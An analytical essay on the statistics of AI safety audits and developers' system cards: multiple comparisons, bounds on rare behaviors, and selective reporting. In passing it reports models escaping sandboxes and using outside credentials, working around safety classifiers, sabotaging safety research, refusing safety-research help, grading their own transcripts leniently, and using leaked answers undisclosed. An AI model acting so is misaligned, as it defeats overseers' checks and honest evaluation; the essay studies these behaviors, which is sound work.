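A retest should use a different judge as well. When Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.6 with other developers' models, it averaged the scores of three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For a flagged category, showing the three scores separately would be more informative, because a regression that appears in only one judge's scores may be a quirk of that judge.

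Scores can also hide what kind of misconduct occurred. Anthropic points out that a model giving detailed help with chemical weapons 25% of the time could get about the same average misuse score as one that always helps sabotage a friend's birthday party. In an exercise with deliberately misaligned models, the raw audit scores could not distinguish some dangerous models from merely erratic ones, so human reviewers had to do it.

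Unrepresentative scenarios are harder to fix, because new scenarios from the same writers may share the old blind spots. Anthropic lists several blind spots in its audit of Mythos 5.1, including very long tasks, work alongside other AI agents, and languages other than English. A regression confined to one of these areas could be large in real use but barely change the average score. Follow-up scenarios should vary the language, length and setting.

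### Behaviors too rare to measure

For some behaviors, an audit will find no cases at all. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent transcripts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a behavior never appears in n transcripts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. Zero cases of sabotage in 950 transcripts are therefore compatible with a rate of up to 0.32%. Zero in 4,100 sessions are compatible with a rate of up to 0.07%, or about 730 cases per million similar sessions. Ruling out a rate of one in a million at the same confidence level takes about 3 million transcripts without a single case.

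If the auditor wants 95% confidence that forty such limits all hold, the 3 becomes 6.7, and the limit for 950 transcripts rises to 0.70%.

Comparing two rare rates takes even more data than bounding one. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, an auditor needs about 235,000 transcripts per model without a correction and 500,000 with Bonferroni.

Anthropic's reviewers discussed behaviors too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterize well, which Anthropic calls an inherent limitation of behavioral testing. If a behavior occurred in one of every 10,000 audit sessions, an audit of 4,100 sessions would have a one in three chance of containing at least one case. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use can catch some of these behaviors. For example, it detected Fable 5.1 working around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

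### What developers do after a category is flagged

System cards describe several kinds of follow-up, though none of the examples here is a retest on fresh scenarios with a stated correction.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that safety in multiple languages worsened by 5.4 percentage points compared with Gemini 3.7 Flash, while general text safety improved by 0.4 points. Google describes the change across non-English languages as a slight regression. Its staff reviewed flagged content by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious".

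Reading the flagged responses is right, but this summary doesn't explain the 5.4-point increase. The automated test presumably produces false positives for the old model too, so they can account for the increase only if they became more common. The card mentions no matching review of the old model's responses and gives no counts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) describes its review in the same words, even though multilingual safety improved by 5.45 points in that release.

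OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the previous production model in ChatGPT and finds no statistically significant difference in disallowed content, except for gore and sexual content. For sexual content, OpenAI applies an additional safeguard outside the model to prevent graphic erotic material. The safeguard may protect users without further testing of the model, but it needs its own test.

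The categories that OpenAI did not flag may still contain regressions. Its table contains hate scores of 1.000, 0.982 and 0.965, which match zero, one and two failures on 57 prompts. If the test is that small, a model could go from no failures to five, a failure rate of 9%, without a statistically significant difference.

Anthropic has automated part of its follow-up. For Claude Opus 4.6, it ran twenty investigator agents in parallel, collected their findings, had a model propose twenty new directions, and repeated this about fifty times. The investigators found that Opus 4.6 reliably refused direct requests for instructions to make controlled substances, but occasionally complied when the same request was phrased more technically. This finding is more useful for fixing the model than a more precise average would be. But it does not show a regression unless investigators search the older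 model just as thoroughly.

Results from an older model can show whether a behavior is new. In one of thousands of trials, an outside partner caught Fable 5.1 exploiting a flaw to read files outside its sandbox, the isolated computer it was supposed to stay in. The partner then searched its earlier results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic could not make the same check for Opus 5 because the partner had fixed the flaw before testing that model.

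## What goes wrong when only the favorable categories are reported?

A developer can follow up every regression it finds and still mislead readers by publishing only its improvements. If two identical models go through an audit of forty independent categories, the chance of at least one statistically significant improvement is 64%, the same as for regressions. A developer that looks only for improvements will therefore usually find some.

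A result can look impressive without being statistically significant. With the invented audit's standard error of 1.0 point, the most favorable of forty unchanged categories appears to improve by 2.2 points on average. If the misconduct rate is 5%, that looks like a 43% reduction. The apparent improvement shrinks as the developer reports more categories, but it disappears only when the developer reports all of them.

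| What the developer reports about two identical models | Average apparent improvement (points) | As a share of a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| The most favorable category | 2.2 | 43% |
| The five most favorable | 1.6 | 32% |
| Every category that looks better, about twenty | 0.8 | 16% |
| All forty | 0 | 0% |

Averaging the selected categories makes the problem worse because the evidence can then look overwhelming. The mean of five independent categories has a standard error of only 0.45 points, so an improvement of 1.6 points would have a p-value of about 0.0004. That p-value is valid only if the developer picked the five categories before seeing the results.

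Selection also exaggerates real improvements. Suppose the new model is truly 1 point better in some category, and the developer reports the category only if the improvement is significant. The observed improvement must then be at least 1.96 points to be reported, and it averages 2.5 points when it is. A true improvement of 2.5 points would be reported as 3.0 on average, so the exaggeration is worst for small effects.

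In the invented audit, a developer that reported only significant improvements would list changes of −3.1, −2.4, −2.2 and −2.0 points, an average drop of 2.4 points, or nearly half of a 5% misconduct rate. Readers would not learn that the average change across all forty categories was zero, or that the strongest result was a regression.

### Correcting only the reported categories

A developer might try to justify such a list by correcting for only the four categories on it. Bonferroni would then multiply the p-value for the −3.1 by four, giving 0.008, and the improvement would be significant. Correcting for all forty categories gives 0.076, which is not significant.

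Correcting for only the four reported categories ignores the thirty-six that the developer searched and left out. If the two models are identical and the developer always reports the four most favorable of forty independent categories, 22% of audits will show a false improvement when the correction covers four categories, compared with 2.5% when it covers all forty.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does nothing to correct for this selection. It classified only one improvement, the −3.1, as significant when applied to all forty categories, but it classifies all four on the list as significant when applied to those alone. This will happen with any list of results that were individually significant at the 5% level, because the threshold for the largest p-value is always 0.05. Once that p-value passes, the procedure also counts every smaller one as significant.

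A reader who knows that the audit had forty categories can redo the Bonferroni correction, which needs only that number. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs the missing p-values, and a hierarchical model, which shrinks the estimates toward their average, needs the missing results. If a reader fits such a model to the four improvements alone, it will shrink them toward their own average of 2.4 points instead of toward zero.

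### How a report becomes one-sided

The crudest way to report selectively is to omit a category. Sometimes the developer has a good reason, such as a bug in the test or a risk that the details would help someone build a weapon. Even then, the developer can usually say that it left the category out and why.

More often, the developer publishes a worse result but puts it where few people will look. OpenAI did this with the increase in GPT-6 Astra's credential searches, which the launch page left out. No summary can discuss sixty metrics, so some omissions are unavoidable, but a summary becomes misleading when the developer consistently chooses the improvements.

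A developer can also call small losses noise while presenting equally small gains as progress. Suppose it mentions in its text any gain larger than one standard error but dismisses any loss smaller than 1.96 standard errors. If the two models are identical and there are forty categories, the developer will mention about six gains and one loss on average.

Anthropic's recent cards contain some evidence against this double standard. Anthropic attributed the difference between two and five successful attacks in its computer-use test to noise, even though the difference favored the new model. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic mentioned a slight rise in input hallucination although it was within the expected noise. Neither card gives a rule for when a difference is large enough to discuss, so these examples don't establish how Anthropic treats the other metrics.

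#### Choosing the older model

The choice of reference model can change a headline without changing any score. Anthropic tested several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most scenarios could be solved only by escaping it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios.

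| Older model | Its rate | Reduction in Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 92% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 85% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 6% |

The claim of less sandbox-breaking is clearly true compared with either older Mythos model. Compared with Opus 5.5, the difference is about four scenarios, with a p-value of roughly 0.7. Help Net Security gives all four older rates, so its readers can see this.

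Chance alone makes it easy to find a favorable comparison. If a new model and three older ones are equally good and have independent errors, the new model has a 50% chance of scoring better than a given older model, but a 75% chance of scoring better than at least one of the three.

A milder example is the June 2026 launch of Mythos 5. In the launch paragraph on alignment, Anthropic compared the model only with Opus 4.8. In the system card's summary, Anthropic added that Mythos 5 was slightly behind Mythos Preview, a model from April. Opus 4.8 is a reasonable comparison, but someone who read only the launch paragraph would not learn that an earlier model had done better.

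Dropping a reference model can also make a comparison fairer. Anthropic stopped reporting some older models on a benchmark of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads) because the attacks came from competitions where attackers had tailored them to those models. A new model would have looked better partly because nobody had yet designed attacks against it.

### Changes in Anthropic's tests

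A developer could also make its record look better by dropping metrics on which its models get worse. Anthropic's behavioral audit has mostly grown. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the April 2026 card for Mythos Preview, describes roughly 30 dimensions and 2,300 sessions per model. By July the audit had 57 metrics and 3,200 sessions, and by September 60 metrics and 4,100 sessions.

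The September card keeps all 57 of the July metrics and adds three, which measure motivated reasoning, attempts to escape a sandbox, and dangerous actions by a model that believes its surroundings are simulated. Anthropic says it added these because models had become more capable of escaping and causing real harm. The July card had also introduced three metrics, including one for condescension, and Anthropic reported that Opus 5 did slightly worse on that one than the other models. The November card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on a model's tendency to publish harmful content to public software repositories. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review that concentrates on what is new, thezvi singles out this section.

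When the list of metrics grows over time, dropping metrics is less of a concern, but emphasizing only the favorable results becomes a greater one. If two models are identical and the metrics are independent, the chance of at least one statistically significant improvement rises from 53% with 30 metrics to 78% with 60.

The separate honesty tests changed more. The July card had five, and the September card kept only two, on factual accuracy and honesty under pressure. The three that disappeared tested whether a model reports flaws in existing data analysis, checks the syntax of an unfamiliar command before running it, and investigates properly before taking a drastic action. Opus 5 had found the flaws in every case of the first test, scored close to the maximum on the second, and solved every problem in the third.

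When nearly every model gets a perfect score, a test is saturated and can no longer show improvement. That is an innocent reason to retire it, and it fits all three. But it can still show a regression, so a developer could rerun such tests with little effort and report them in one line, mentioning any score that falls.

Saturation also doesn't mean that the underlying problem has gone away. The July card's "Overconfidence" section contained the nearly saturated test of command syntax. An AI model that reviewed a draft of the card told Anthropic that the draft understated internal measurements of Opus 5 making confident claims and later retracting them. Anthropic revised the draft and said it planned to develop new metrics for overconfidence. None of the three metrics added to the audit in September measures overconfidence.

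The two honesty tests added in September don't look like an attempt to find easier ones. One measured whether a model grades transcripts more leniently when told that Claude wrote them, and Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show this bias clearly. The other measured whether a model uses leaked answers without disclosing it, and Mythos 5.1's results were mixed.

The September card's contents list also omits two kinds of outside comparison found in earlier cards. The contents page that Anthropic published for the April card lists a section comparing Claude with other developers' models, using the audit tool Petri. The July card included a report by the UK AI Security Institute. An outside tester may not have had time before the September release, but a sentence explaining each absence would spare readers from guessing.

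### The unmentioned result in the Fable 5.1 card

The clearest documented case of a developer leaving out an audit result comes from Anthropic's own card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave a near-final draft of the alignment chapter to an instance of Claude Mythos 5. The model could read many internal Slack channels, including most of the discussion of the assessment, and could send other AI agents to check particular points. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out important concerns, and requested a short opinion to publish.

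The review called the draft accurate and unusually candid, and the figures that the reviewer spot-checked matched the underlying data. Its reservations, it said, "concern selection rather than accuracy". There were three:

1. Anthropic's staff had grouped an incident in which the model read files outside its sandbox with two other observations, which the card covered only in aggregate.
2. The card did not mention a borderline audit result on a sensitive-content dimension. The result was within noise, and changes at the product level had since addressed it.
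3. The list of the audit's blind spots left out some gaps that staff had identified, such as thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviors.

The reviewer did not consider any of these a material misrepresentation.

Anthropic published the review with a reply. It said it could not describe the two other observations without permission from third parties, and that it considered both less concerning than the incident it had reported. It regarded the difficulty of measuring very rare behaviors as an inherent limit of this kind of testing. Anthropic said it had left out the audit result because the result was within noise.

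That defense is partly reasonable. Discussing every borderline result among 180 comparisons would make the important ones hard to find. Anthropic also charts every metric, so readers can probably see the score the reviewer meant, though they don't know which one it is. The chapter's key findings begin with the slight regression from Opus 5. A developer trying to hide bad news would be unlikely to start there or to publish a criticism of its own omissions.

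But a result within noise can still reflect a real worsening, so a borderline result in a sensitive category is a reason to collect more data. The reply doesn't mention a retest.

Anthropic also doesn't consistently leave out results that could be noise. The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Mythos 5 on factual accuracy, within the error bars, and that it used leaked answers more often than three older models, though not significantly. Both results come from separate tests with their own sections, so the inconsistency doesn't imply bad faith. But Anthropic still chose which noisy results to mention, and it didn't state a rule that readers could check that choice against.

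The omission looks minor, and one borderline result is weak evidence of how Anthropic chooses what to report. The reviewer was also not independent, since it was an Anthropic model that had judged the audit's transcripts and was one of the older models in the comparison. Its main advantage was access, because a reader outside the company could not have known that a result had been left out.

### Evidence from medicine, leaderboards and system cards

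Medicine has studied this problem for much longer, because researchers often register a trial's outcomes before it starts. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015 with their original plans, and found undeclared discrepancies in 58. The published articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial.

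These figures measure poor disclosure, not favorable selection. Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers declared the change, and they did not assess whether the undeclared changes made treatments look better. On that question, they cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies. Eight of those studies examined the direction of the changes and found that switching outcomes favored significant results in half the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often couldn't see the results that researchers had left out.

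The best evidence from AI comes from rankings of models' ability. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions there in the month before it released Llama 4.

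To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. A company that published only the higher score would still move up four places. If the margins are 95% intervals and a company submitted 27 identical copies, the highest score would exceed the model's true score by about 21 points on average.

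The researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Their simulation is harder to use because the paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 versions in another.

The experiment proves that choosing the best score inflates a ranking, but it doesn't show how much any company gained. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of other companies' private versions. They disclose that many of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

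The closest thing to a systematic comparison of system cards comes from the Norwegian research institute Simula. *Simula's CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its main complaint is that the card disclosed regressions quietly under a reassuring headline. The card reported that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, and that it handled self-harm risks and prompt injection less well. Simula's researchers found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

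Whether the regressions were reported quietly is partly a matter of opinion, since the card's executive summary does mention regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. On prompt injection, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use tests and achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark. Simula calls the same area a regression. Both descriptions can be accurate because they depend on which test and which older model the writer chooses.

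Simula worked from published documents, so it could detect poor emphasis but not results a developer never published. No comparable study has measured that kind of selection in safety audits. A study like COMPare would need audit plans dated before the results, and the cards discussed here don't include any.

### Making selection harder

#### Plans published in advance

A developer could publish such a plan before the final audit. It would list the categories, the older models, the statistical test and the rule for deciding which results the summary mentions. If the scenarios need to stay secret, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the full plan, a short code computed from the text that would no longer match if anyone changed the plan. An outside auditor could later check the plan against the hash.

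The plan has to allow changes, because new dangers appear during training. The CONSORT guidelines for reporting medical trials let researchers change an outcome if they declare and explain the change. But such a rule needs enforcement. All five journals in COMPare endorsed CONSORT, yet they published only 23 of the 58 correction letters that Goldacre and colleagues sent, and two rejected every letter.

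#### A complete table

If a developer would do only one of the two, a complete table would be more useful than a plan. Each category would have a row with the number of relevant scenarios, both models' results, the difference and its standard error. For rare behaviors, the row would give raw counts. Readers could then apply any correction in this report themselves and easily show when a summary was one-sided. Retired tests could stay in the table for a release or two, with their last scores and the reasons they were dropped.

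Anthropic already charts all sixty metrics, so it would mainly need to print the numbers behind the charts. Sixty rows would add perhaps two pages to a card of more than 200.

Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish the score of every version a company submits, with no option to withdraw it. The table in a safety audit should likewise show how many snapshots of the new model the developer audited and how it chose the one it released.

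#### The same standard for gains and losses

The summary needs the same rule for gains and losses, such as mentioning every difference larger than two standard errors. A developer could reasonably use a lower threshold for losses, but not for gains, since a missed regression usually does more damage than an overlooked improvement.

#### Outside auditors

An outside auditor can check things that readers can't, including whether the table is complete, but also needs the right to publish. In the July card, Anthropic reproduced the UK AI Security Institute's findings verbatim, including the unfavorable finding that Opus 5 partly refused to help with safety research in 11.1% of cases, compared with 7.2% for Mythos 5. The institute also wrote that its results had substantial limitations, partly because the models could distinguish its tests from real use when asked.

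This arrangement protects the report's wording but doesn't guarantee its inclusion. Developers and testers should agree on publication before testing starts, including any permission the developer will need to describe the results. Otherwise a third party's veto can keep an observation out of the card, as happened with the two observations in the Fable 5.1 review.

#### What the law requires

In the United States and several other places, the law requires researchers to register clinical trials and specify their outcomes in advance. AI developers face looser rules. Anthropic says the rules it complies with include California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. California's act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. It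 also prohibits materially misleading statements about such risks. The EU code asks developers to report on systemic risks, mainly to regulators.

Neither appears to require a complete table of behavior scores, a correction for multiple comparisons, or equal treatment of gains and losses. A seriously one-sided account of sabotage tests might still break California's rule on misleading statements, but a one-sided account of sycophancy probably would not, because sycophancy is rarely a catastrophic risk.
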